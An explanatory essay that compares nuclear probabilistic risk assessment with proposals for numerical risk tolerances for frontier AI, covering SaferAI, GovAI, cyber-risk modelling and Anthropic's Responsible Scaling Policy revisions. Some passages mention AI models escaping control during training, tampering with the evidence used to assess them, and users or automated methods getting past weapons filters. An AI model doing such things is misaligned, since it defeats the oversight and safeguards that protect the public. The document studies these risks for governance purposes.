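A reactor that suffers core damage once in 10,000 years exposes its neighbours to a risk much smaller than 1 in 10,000 a year, because the containment building usually holds, the wind may blow away from them, and people can leave. The British upper limit for a member of the public is 200 times higher than the American objective for prompt deaths, but a British operator who merely met the limit would still have to keep reducing the risk, whereas the American regulator is largely satisfied when its objective is met.

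### From an event tree to a number

Probabilistic risk assessment calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of individual failures. Nuclear analysts use fault trees, as in aviation, and also event trees, which start from something going wrong and work forwards, branching wherever a safety system could work or fail.

HSE gives a simplified example. The main pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail about once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut down automatically, but this shutdown fails about once in 100,000 attempts. The fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so an emergency water supply has to take over. Suppose this supply fails once in 1,000 attempts.

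| Does the reactor shut down? | Does emergency water arrive? | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Safe | about 10⁻² |
| Yes | No | Fuel overheats after shutdown | 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ |
| No | Not considered | Fuel overheats at power | 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ |

HSE's working rule was that no single sequence should lead to a serious release more than once in 10 million years (10⁻⁷ per year). The failed shutdown just meets this limit. The failed water supply is a hundred times too frequent, so the assessor would demand a second emergency supply. If the two supplies failed independently, the frequency would drop to 10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per year.

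But both supplies might use electric pumps. If the electricity fails once in 10,000 times, both pumps stop, which adds 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ to the total, ten times the permitted frequency. The assessor could then ask for a second change to the design, so that one of the pumps runs on steam. A power cut would disable only the other pump, and the total would fall back to about 10⁻⁸.

A real assessment contains many thousands of such sequences. Analysts add up the frequencies of those that end in core damage, then estimate how often the containment would fail, and finally estimate how many people the release would harm. Each stage is less certain than the one before, which is one reason American regulators prefer to work with the first two stages.

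Unlike aviation regulators, HSE was willing to put a number on the reliability of software. It would credit a computer-based safety system with no better than one failure in 10,000 demands, which is close to the level that Littlewood, one of HSE's outside advisers on the document, thought testing could support. This modest figure was enough because HSE also insisted on a simpler hardwired system as a backup, so the design didn't depend on the software alone.

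### The Reactor Safety Study and the accident record

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full application of the method to nuclear power. A team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT produced it for the NRC. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and its summary compared the danger to the public with the danger from meteorites.

The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the stated margins of error were "greatly understated". There was little data on failures, and the study's team had trouble accounting for failures with a common cause and for the behaviour of operators. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later,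 when American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of a core melt by then was about 1 in 40.

Power reactors worldwide had run for about 20,000 reactor-years by 2025. Five large reactors had suffered severe core damage in three accidents: one reactor at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one damaged reactor per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700. Counting partial melting in several early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the rate.

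This is worse than the American benchmark of one in 10,000, though three accidents are too few to prove much. If every reactor in the world had exactly met the benchmark, the expected number of accidents by now would be two, and the chance of three or more would be about one in three. With the Reactor Safety Study's figure of 1 in 20,000, the chance falls to about 8%. The record is therefore compatible with the benchmark but fits the study's estimate somewhat poorly. It provides no support for claims of one in a million, which would take far more operating experience to check.

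Fukushima is harder for defenders to set aside than Chernobyl, whose reactor was of a type that Western regulators would not have licensed. Two of Fukushima's damaged reactors were of the same general type as one of the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed. A tsunami flooded the site and disabled most of the emergency power. An analyst who assumed that the backup generators would fail independently of each other, and that the three reactors would too, would have put the chance of three meltdowns in one week at practically zero.

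Risk estimates for individual plants have also been inconsistent. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the nuclear industry, compared operators' risk studies and found unexpected differences between nearly identical plants. Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee have the same design and owner, yet in the first calculations an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was twice as likely. The group also reported that a backup shutdown system at General Electric plants had proved much less reliable in practice than in the risk studies.

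Fukushima also showed that the figures don't measure all the harm from an accident. Radiation killed few people, if any, but more than 150,000 left their homes. The American health objectives count deaths but not contaminated land. NRC staff had recognised this after Chernobyl but advised against a numerical goal for contamination because the tools for predicting it were weak. The commissioners reconsidered the question after Fukushima and decided in 2013 to improve their cost-benefit guidance instead.

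### The defence of the method

Regulators who use probabilistic risk assessment treat its totals as approximate. HSE warned that an overall failure chance of one in a million meant only that the risk was about a hundred times smaller than familiar ones such as death on the road, and should not be taken literally. HSE also assumed that human error and other factors left out of the calculations could make a large release up to ten times more likely.

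Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment say its main use is to find weak points. Their best example is the Reactor Safety Study, which found that small leaks, minor disturbances and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. In the later accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Lewis's group criticized the study's error margins but wanted the NRC to use the method more. In 1988 the NRC asked every company running a nuclear plant to search it for weaknesses, and most did so with a probabilistic assessment.

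This is a good argument for doing the analysis, but a weaker one for believing that a particular plant meets a particular target. If every number in the tree is three times too low, the ranking of the sequences stays the same, so an analyst can still learn that shared electricity is the weak point of a cooling system. The total, however, would be at least three times too low, and a plant calculated to be just under the limit would actually be over it. The ranking also omits any danger that nobody put in the tree, such as a wave higher than the sea wall.

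### What made the numbers count

A regulator that doubts the totals can still find them very useful if somebody else has to produce and defend them. In Britain, building or running a nuclear installation requires a licence, and the licence requires an adequate safety case. Operators can choose their own risk measures, but they have to give inspectors enough information to compare the plant with ONR's figures. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the submission for a new reactor design, makes this comparison line by line and uses the broadly acceptable level as its target instead of the upper limit.

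The body that sets the figures is separate from the companies that have to meet them. Chauncey Starr wanted the public to decide how much risk to accept. He thought that owners had strong reasons to avoid wrecking an expensive reactor, and so might often demand more safety than the public would. But he still wanted the NRC to set requirements for remote sites and containment buildings, which protect the neighbours but not the owner's investment.

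ONR's draft also says that inspectors should not accept a temporary period of high risk merely because it is short or because the annual figure stays under the limit. If a plant exceeds an upper level, its operator has to show that no practicable improvement is available in the short term and present a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, ONR should consider shutting down the plant.

Regulators can also refuse permission before a plant is built. In January 2022 the NRC denied an application from the start-up Oklo to build a small reactor in Idaho because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. The agency had not found that the reactor exceeded a risk limit.

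## The proposal to give frontier AI a numerical risk tolerance

Nuclear regulators choose a figure for acceptable risk and compare plants with it. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, proposed that AI developers do something similar. Most of them work at SaferAI, which also scores companies against the framework. They found that company safety policies generally did not build on the risk management literature, and were especially concerned that the policies lacked a well-defined risk tolerance. Without one, a developer can let risk rise with every new model, because it never said at what point its safeguards would stop being good enough.

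### From a tolerance to a stopping rule

Campos and colleagues want a developer to first state its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity over a period, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. If the severity is hard to measure, the developer may describe the harm in words and give its maximum probability. Their example is a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The example illustrates the form of a tolerance, and 10% would be far looser than the limits in aviation or nuclear power. A developer whose tolerance differed much from the norms of other industries would have to justify the difference, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis.

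The proposal also describes the tolerance as a product of probability and severity, but that product can be the same for frequent small losses and a rare catastrophe. A usable tolerance has to state the two numbers separately, as the proposal's examples do.

The proposal cites the FAA's one-in-a-billion figure as a precedent. A tolerance for all the harm AI might cause is closer to the overall target from which the British authority derived that figure, and developers would likewise have to divide it up. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests doing this with a risk "budget". A developer that wants its models to be good at programming could allocate more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks, leaving less for other risks.

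The developer then works out how harm could happen. It starts with published lists of hazards, and also has people probe the model without a fixed list to find dangers that nobody anticipated. One such danger arose when models became able to read very long inputs, because a model that never learned some piece of dangerous biology in training could then help an attacker who gave it the relevant documents. For the most severe and probable hazards, the developer builds risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a hazard leads to harm, with probabilities where somebody can estimate them. Fault trees and event trees serve the same purpose for a nuclear reactor.

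Nobody can observe the yearly probability of an attack directly, so the developer needs a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of how high the risk is. This is usually a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, but most such scores have no clear meaning outside the test. Campos and colleagues therefore suggest asking experts which hacking task a model would have to be able to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points. The developer can then test its models on that task.

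A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. For security, it might be a grade for how hard the model is to steal. For misuse, it might be the number of times per month that users bypass the model's safeguards. For models that have become capable of serious harm, it would be positive evidence that they won't cause that harm. In early 2025, no method could give strong assurance of this for a large language model.

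The developer sets the indicators in pairs, matching a capability score with a level of control. In a fictional example from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, requires the third level of a published security scale. That combination is supposed to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. Choosing any two of the tolerance, the capability score and the level of control fixes the third. Developers have few safeguards against the most severe risks, so in practice they would often have to limit capability.

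If a developer can't reach the required level of control, it must pause development until it can. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends doing most of this work before the final training run, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and the pressure to compromise grows as release approaches. The developer would predict which thresholds the model is likely to cross, then keep measuring during training and after release. Unlike an aircraft, which endangers nobody until it flies, an AI system could conceivably get out of human control while it is still in training.

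Inside the company, a senior manager owns each risk and makes the decisions about it. A chief risk officer, who owns none of the risks, challenges those decisions, and the board and independent auditors check both.

Campos and colleagues admit that existing methods could not rigorously demonstrate that a developer who met the control thresholds would stay below the tolerance. This could soon matter. According to a later study by some of the same researchers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 55% of the Cybench tasks by October 2025, close to the 60% in Campos and colleagues' example.

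### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose society will tolerate 0.001 mass-casualty attacks a year that happen because of help from AI, or one every thousand years. Each year, 20 people or groups attempt a mass-casualty attack. Each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI and a 0.1% chance with unrestricted help from a new model. The table also shows the results for 200 attackers.

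| | 20 attackers a year | 200 attackers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attacks without AI | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Expected attacks with unrestricted help | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Added by AI | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| Share of the added risk that safeguards must remove | about 94% | about 99.4% |

The last row follows from the tolerance and the added risk:

required share = 1 − tolerance ÷ added risk = 1 − 0.001 ÷ 0.018 ≈ 94%

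At 99.4%, the safeguards can let through only a tenth as much as at 94%. The difference between the two figures comes entirely from the number of attackers, which no test of the model can measure.

The same numbers give a capability threshold. With 20 attackers, the added risk reaches the tolerance when help from the model raises each attacker's chance of success by 0.005 percentage points, from 0.01% to 0.015%. Only a model that raises the chance further needs safeguards against this risk. With 200 attackers, the threshold is 0.0105%, which probably no experiment could distinguish from 0.01%.

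If the best safeguards available remove only 90% of the added risk, then with 20 attackers, 0.0018 attacks a year remain. That is almost twice the tolerance, so the developer has to stop. It could resume once it had better safeguards, or settle for a less capable model whose unrestricted help raised the chance of success to no more than 0.06%.

The 94% is not the share of harmful requests that a filter has to block. If a filter has a 94% chance of blocking each harmful request independently, somebody who rewords a request 50 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). One answer may not be enough to build a working weapon, so the risk could still be low. But the developer needs a risk model to convert the share of requests blocked into an estimate of attacks prevented.

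The tolerance in this example covers only the marginal risk from AI. It applies to all AI systems combined, since Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as the aggregate risk from AI that society will accept. If five developers each allowed themselves 0.001 attacks a year, the total could reach 0.005.

### Deciding with the number or only consulting it

The stopping rule makes decisions depend heavily on the tolerance. Eight months earlier, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) had made a more cautious proposal in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They distinguished two ways of using a risk threshold.

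A company can use the risk threshold directly, by estimating each model's risk and comparing the estimate with the threshold before release. In the worked example, an estimate of 0.0018 attacks a year would count against releasing the model. The company can also use the risk threshold indirectly, to decide where to set its capability thresholds. In the example, it would calculate that a model reaches the limit if it raises an attacker's chance of success to 0.015%, find a test that such a model would only just pass, and then rely mainly on that test. The proposal's precedent for indirect use is the American nuclear regulator, which uses its safety goals to judge whether plants need new requirements.

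They mainly recommend the indirect use. For both uses, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them until risk estimates become more reliable. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. A company could also keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability has large benefits or there are good reasons to doubt the estimates.

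That latitude is reasonable when the estimates are poor, but it makes the risk tolerance much less binding. Koessler and colleagues call current estimates highly unreliable, so a company could always find a reason to disregard an inconvenient one. Involving the board or a regulator helps only if they are willing to say no.

Even a risk threshold that only informs decisions has some advantages over capability thresholds chosen without one. It puts different dangers on one scale, whereas a company that sets its limits for biology and hacking separately may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

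A risk threshold can also be more permissive than a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a capability threshold too strict, for example if hardly anybody who wants to misuse the capability has access to the model.

Whoever writes the threshold has to specify whether it applies to each hazard separately or to all of them together. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards together, which is about the same total. An AI company that applied the 100 in a million limit to each of three hazards separately would allow three times the total risk.

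The period matters too, because a threshold for harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The type of causation also matters, since a threshold might include attacks carried out with a model's help but leave out the harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

### What researchers have estimated since 2025

Several groups have tried to supply the missing inputs. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) started from the method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use. They argue that an AI system, besides lacking separate parts with known failure rates, may fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running.

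Their assessors review a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access. They trace paths forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that could cause them. For each path, they estimate likelihood and severity. They choose wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

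In the worked example, a band would replace the added risk of 0.018 attacks a year with a range from 0.01 to 0.1. The safeguards would then have to remove between 90% and 99% of the risk. This range shows the uncertainty better than the single figure of 94%, but the developer would still have to decide which end of the band to plan for.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) went further and published numbers. They built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each model calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Errors multiply too, so an expert whose estimates are 50% too high on all four factors gets a total about five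 times the true value.

To estimate the chance of success, they split each attack into the steps listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every step does, and the experts judged how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had. The calculation therefore does not assume that the steps are independent, an assumption that caused much trouble in nuclear risk studies.

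The researchers first used case studies and reports on real attacks to estimate the damage without AI. They then asked cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could complete a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench, another set of hacking tests. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the ransomware model, an expert might have to consider ten factors at five levels of AI ability, or 50 combinations. For each combination, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated everything again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, notes that the nuclear industry also relies on this kind of expert judgement and that the procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence.

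This takes weeks or months for a single scenario. To cover all nine, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. They then ran simulations that repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

The best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. A model that could solve every task in the two tests would increase it significantly more. AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and doing the damage. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios.

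The estimates were very uncertain. Human experts estimated much larger increases in the ransomware scenario than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, with the simulated experts within 6% of the humans on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. A few very high values pulled the human average above the range containing the middle half of the results.

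Some individual answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the level without AI, apparently because they overlooked that level, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

A tenfold error in the estimated risk would change the conclusion of the worked example. If the true added risk is a tenth of 0.018, safeguards need to remove only 44% of it, which a mediocre filter might achieve. If it is ten times higher than 0.018, they need to remove 99.4%. Ransomware risk is comparatively easy to estimate, because criminals carry out many attacks every year and leave evidence behind. Mass-casualty attacks are rare, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no relevant historical data on people losing control of AI.

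### The dispute over precision

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own trade body, concludes that developers should mostly use capability thresholds for now. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) concedes that risk thresholds provide the most direct link to harm in society, and that a capability threshold can miss how people will actually use a model. But AI developers lack aviation's long records, face new kinds of failure and would have to predict how whole societies interact with their products. The Forum considers capability thresholds an effective compromise because developers can at least measure capabilities.

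The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds another difficulty, deliberate misuse, which aviation's methods largely leave out. The Forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have an obvious interest in a system that doesn't commit them to a number, but the studies by Murray and colleagues and Wisakanto and colleagues support the Forum's description of the difficulties.

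The compromise has a drawback, however. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a capability score as an input to a risk model, but developers often treat it as the output. A developer that never estimates the risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are sufficient. In the worked example, a developer could measure its model's abilities perfectly and still not know whether it needed to remove 94% or 99.4% of the added risk.

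Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single numerical score hides uncertainty and creates a false sense of precision, particularly when people use it to compare different kinds of danger. The Reactor Safety Study, for example, understated its margins of error, and AI risk modellers have less data and rely more on opinion.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed safety frameworks from five AI developers in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligent AI to be disastrous if anyone builds it with current knowledge. They found that none of the frameworks stated an acceptable level of residual risk or described a process for producing probabilities. They argue that this makes the frameworks overconfident, because a developer that lists the dangers it can foresee and guards against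 each one is implicitly assuming that everything missing from the list is negligible.

They answer the charge of false precision by arguing that a developer should put a number on its uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and then improve it. A developer that understands little should give a very wide estimate, and outsiders can learn something from that width that they can't learn from a capability threshold. They say that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds that would make it stop. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people who call a risk "moderate" may have very different numbers of attackers in mind.

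This is a good reason to publish estimates, though it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to use in enforcing a tolerance. Collman and colleagues also predict that an honest estimate would show that scaling AI further is reckless. They may be right, but the estimates published so far are of economic damage from cyberattacks, and they are far too uncertain to settle a question about catastrophe.

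Much of the dispute is about who should bear the consequences of not knowing how large a risk is. A capability threshold usually lets a developer proceed until a test gives a worrying result, whereas a regulator using a risk tolerance could insist that the upper end of the estimated range stay below the limit. A developer that knew little would then have to build stronger safeguards or do more research. Koessler and colleagues recommend such a margin of safety, especially for large and irreversible harms. However, it would sometimes delay or block a useful model that was in fact safe.

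A strict rule also gives companies a motive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask outside assessors about only one step each, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. This makes it harder for an assessor to push the total estimate towards a desired result, but the assessor may also miss connections between the steps. For example, anyone skilled enough to grow a pathogen probably knows how to spread it.

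Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probabilities with fixed requirements, such as the aviation rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. This approach would also suit critics such as Dobbe, who prefer explicit constraints. It is hard to guarantee that current AI models meet such requirements, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems that can be proved safe.

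### Total risk and marginal risk

A developer with a good risk estimate still has to decide what to compare it with. It could use a fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2023, or a moving one, counting only what its new model adds to the risk from everything already available. The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with both. A fixed baseline may hold back a careful company while less careful ones release similar models anyway, and it doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. A moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which many small additions accumulate.

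Suppose developers release ten models in succession, each adding 0.0009 attacks a year to the previous level. Each model passes a marginal limit of 0.001, but together they add 0.009 attacks a year. Ziosi and colleagues note that European transport regulation has a comparable principle, that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. This principle doesn't let risk grow, because it compares the new system's total risk with the old system's. AI developers who count only the risk each model adds lack this protection, and they also don't agree on a baseline.

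Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but they insist on measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They also warn that if companies include their competitors' future models in the baseline, each company could justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

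### Who may choose the figure

Deciding how much risk to accept is separate from estimating how much risk there is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) offers principles and case studies for governments and companies that want to define intolerable risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the paper includes harms such as deception and discrimination, which are harder to count than deaths.

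Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other fields usually set risk tolerances by looking at the risks people already take or by copying each other's figures. Less often, they weigh costs against benefits. Copying gives no clear answer for large accidents, because the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

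The Dutch nuclear limit gets stricter faster than the number of deaths grows. It is 1 in 100,000 per year for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. If a mass-casualty attack meant 1,000 deaths, the invented tolerance in the worked example would be a million times looser than the Dutch limit, although it covers the whole world instead of one plant. Extending the Dutch formula to the death of everyone on Earth would give a limit of about 2 × 10⁻²³ per year, and nobody could demonstrate that AI met it.

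The British regulator allows a nuclear station to impose a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 10,000 on any member of the public. If human extinction had that same yearly probability, each person would face exactly the maximum allowed risk. A higher tolerance for extinction would therefore exceed the limit for every person, even before considering the loss of everyone at once.

Weighing costs and benefits is harder for AI than for most technologies. Maritime regulators derived an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit from aviation's record, using airline revenue as a proxy for the benefit. But much of the good that AI might do, such as scientific discoveries, wouldn't show up in any company's revenue. The people who benefit may also be different from those who are harmed.

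In principle, everybody in this debate agrees that the companies shouldn't have the final say. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process. The Frontier Model Forum says the question requires public discussion and appropriate governance. Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance before certifying an AI system for release.

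They disagree about what should happen in the meantime. Campos and colleagues want developers to set and publish their own tolerances, after consulting the public, until regulators take over. One objection is that a company would then choose how much danger to impose on strangers who never agreed to it. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make that choice whenever they release a model. A published figure would at least make the choice visible. Regulators might still adopt a lax figure, since they often copy existing ones.

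A national regulator would have a better claim than a company to set the tolerance, but only on behalf of its own citizens. Passengers choose to fly, and the neighbours of a nuclear plant can usually vote for the government that licenses it. But a biological attack planned with the help of an American model could kill people in countries that had no part in setting the American tolerance. International bodies, which already publish risk thresholds for shipping and aviation, may be better placed to set a limit for such cases.

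## Anthropic: from a promise to pause to published risk reports

Until a regulator sets a risk tolerance for AI, any tolerance has to come from the developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a safety framework since September 2023. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic has used words, not figures, to state how much risk it will accept. In the early versions, it promised to pause if it couldn't keep the risk that low. It withdrew this promise in February 2026 and began publishing regular reports on how risky its models are.

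### "Acceptable levels"

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each of which matched a range of model abilities with a set of safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

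Anthropic gave no figure for "acceptable" risk. In practice, it treated a model as acceptable once the model had the safeguards for its level. A list of safeguards is at least fairly easy to check.

The rules became less specific over time. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy in its public log of changes and admitted several small shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. The policy also required a safety margin, a sixfold gap in scale between the tested model and the threshold, but the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish it. Version 2.0 dropped that margin because nobody could predict it with confidence. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold.

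In May 2025, the month Anthropic first released a model with ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. This is plausible, but a company that can revise its standard in the same month it has to meet it is less constrained than a nuclear operator.

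By early 2026 Anthropic was also finding it hard to measure whether its models had crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around a three-column table. The first column lists capability thresholds, and the second describes what Anthropic plans to do about each one whatever its competitors do. The third recommends measures for the whole industry that Anthropic says would keep catastrophic risk "reliably low". These recommendations are closest to the old promise to pause, but Anthropic states that it can't commit to following them on its own.

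Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One concrete goal was to develop an automated method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed in October 2026, almost three months early. A result like this could serve as a key control indicator, though it compares two ways of attacking the filters and doesn't establish how many real attackers would get through.

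Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
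- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments of that kind. It must then reduce risk at least as much as they do.

In a close race, neither commitment may apply, because the first lapses if a competitor is only slightly behind and the second lapses if even one competitor is careless. The promise to delay is therefore firmest when Anthropic has little to lose by delaying, or when everyone else is already being careful. In version 3.1 the company added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and in the current version it says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

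### A threshold for automated research

The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to define a capability threshold. Anthropic worries that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that every other danger arrives sooner than anyone can prepare for it. A developer can cross the threshold in one of two ways. Its models could be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically because of automation. Anthropic has defined the second condition in three ways within five months:

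| Version | Rate of progress that counts as dramatic acceleration |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Double the rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Double that rate, and also double the fastest rate sustained without such help over at least three model generations |

"Double" means two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, together they improve ninefold. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. When Anthropic introduced this definition in version 3.1, it noted that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to double the rate of progress.

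The July revision can change whether the threshold is met. Suppose that without AI, progress would have slowed from a ninefold to a threefold improvement per year, and that AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. Under version 3.1, the rate has doubled, because one year now brings two years' worth of threefold improvement (3 × 3 = 9). Under version 3.4, the yearly improvement would also have to reach 81-fold (9 × 9), so the threshold is far from met. Anthropic's reason is that a steady overall pace is weak evidence of a coming runaway acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect. That argument is fair, but AI would already account for half of all progress in this example, and nobody would have to treat that as a warning.

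For a developer that crosses the threshold, the industry recommendations call for a "strong argument" on three points:

- No user or team, even with the backing of a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the model. This would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute.
- Malicious employees with the highest level of access don't gain significant help in causing a catastrophe either. The developer would need controls that even its chief executive couldn't get around.
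- Nobody has trained the models to have dangerous goals, on purpose or by accident, or they are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so the developer must consider whether they have tampered with the evidence.

This list is demanding, and its third point addresses a problem that aviation doesn't have, since an aircraft can't falsify its own test results. But the list uses "strong" and "significantly" where older industries use numbers. In the invented example with 20 attackers a year, a model used up the tolerance by raising each attacker's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.015%. That is an increase of 50%, or 0.005 percentage points, and a developer could argue from these figures either that it is significant or that it isn't. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about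 what counts as a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is more modest. The company plans to research ambitious security measures, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, examine its models' behaviour and publish what it finds. It expects to lead the industry in these practices but makes no guarantee about how safe AI this advanced will be.

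*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), based this decision on the company's overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. The safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because only one is about a particular model. But the policy requires outside review only for reports that cover highly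 capable models, so whether a report needs review will depend on which models are eventually labelled highly capable.

### Risk in words

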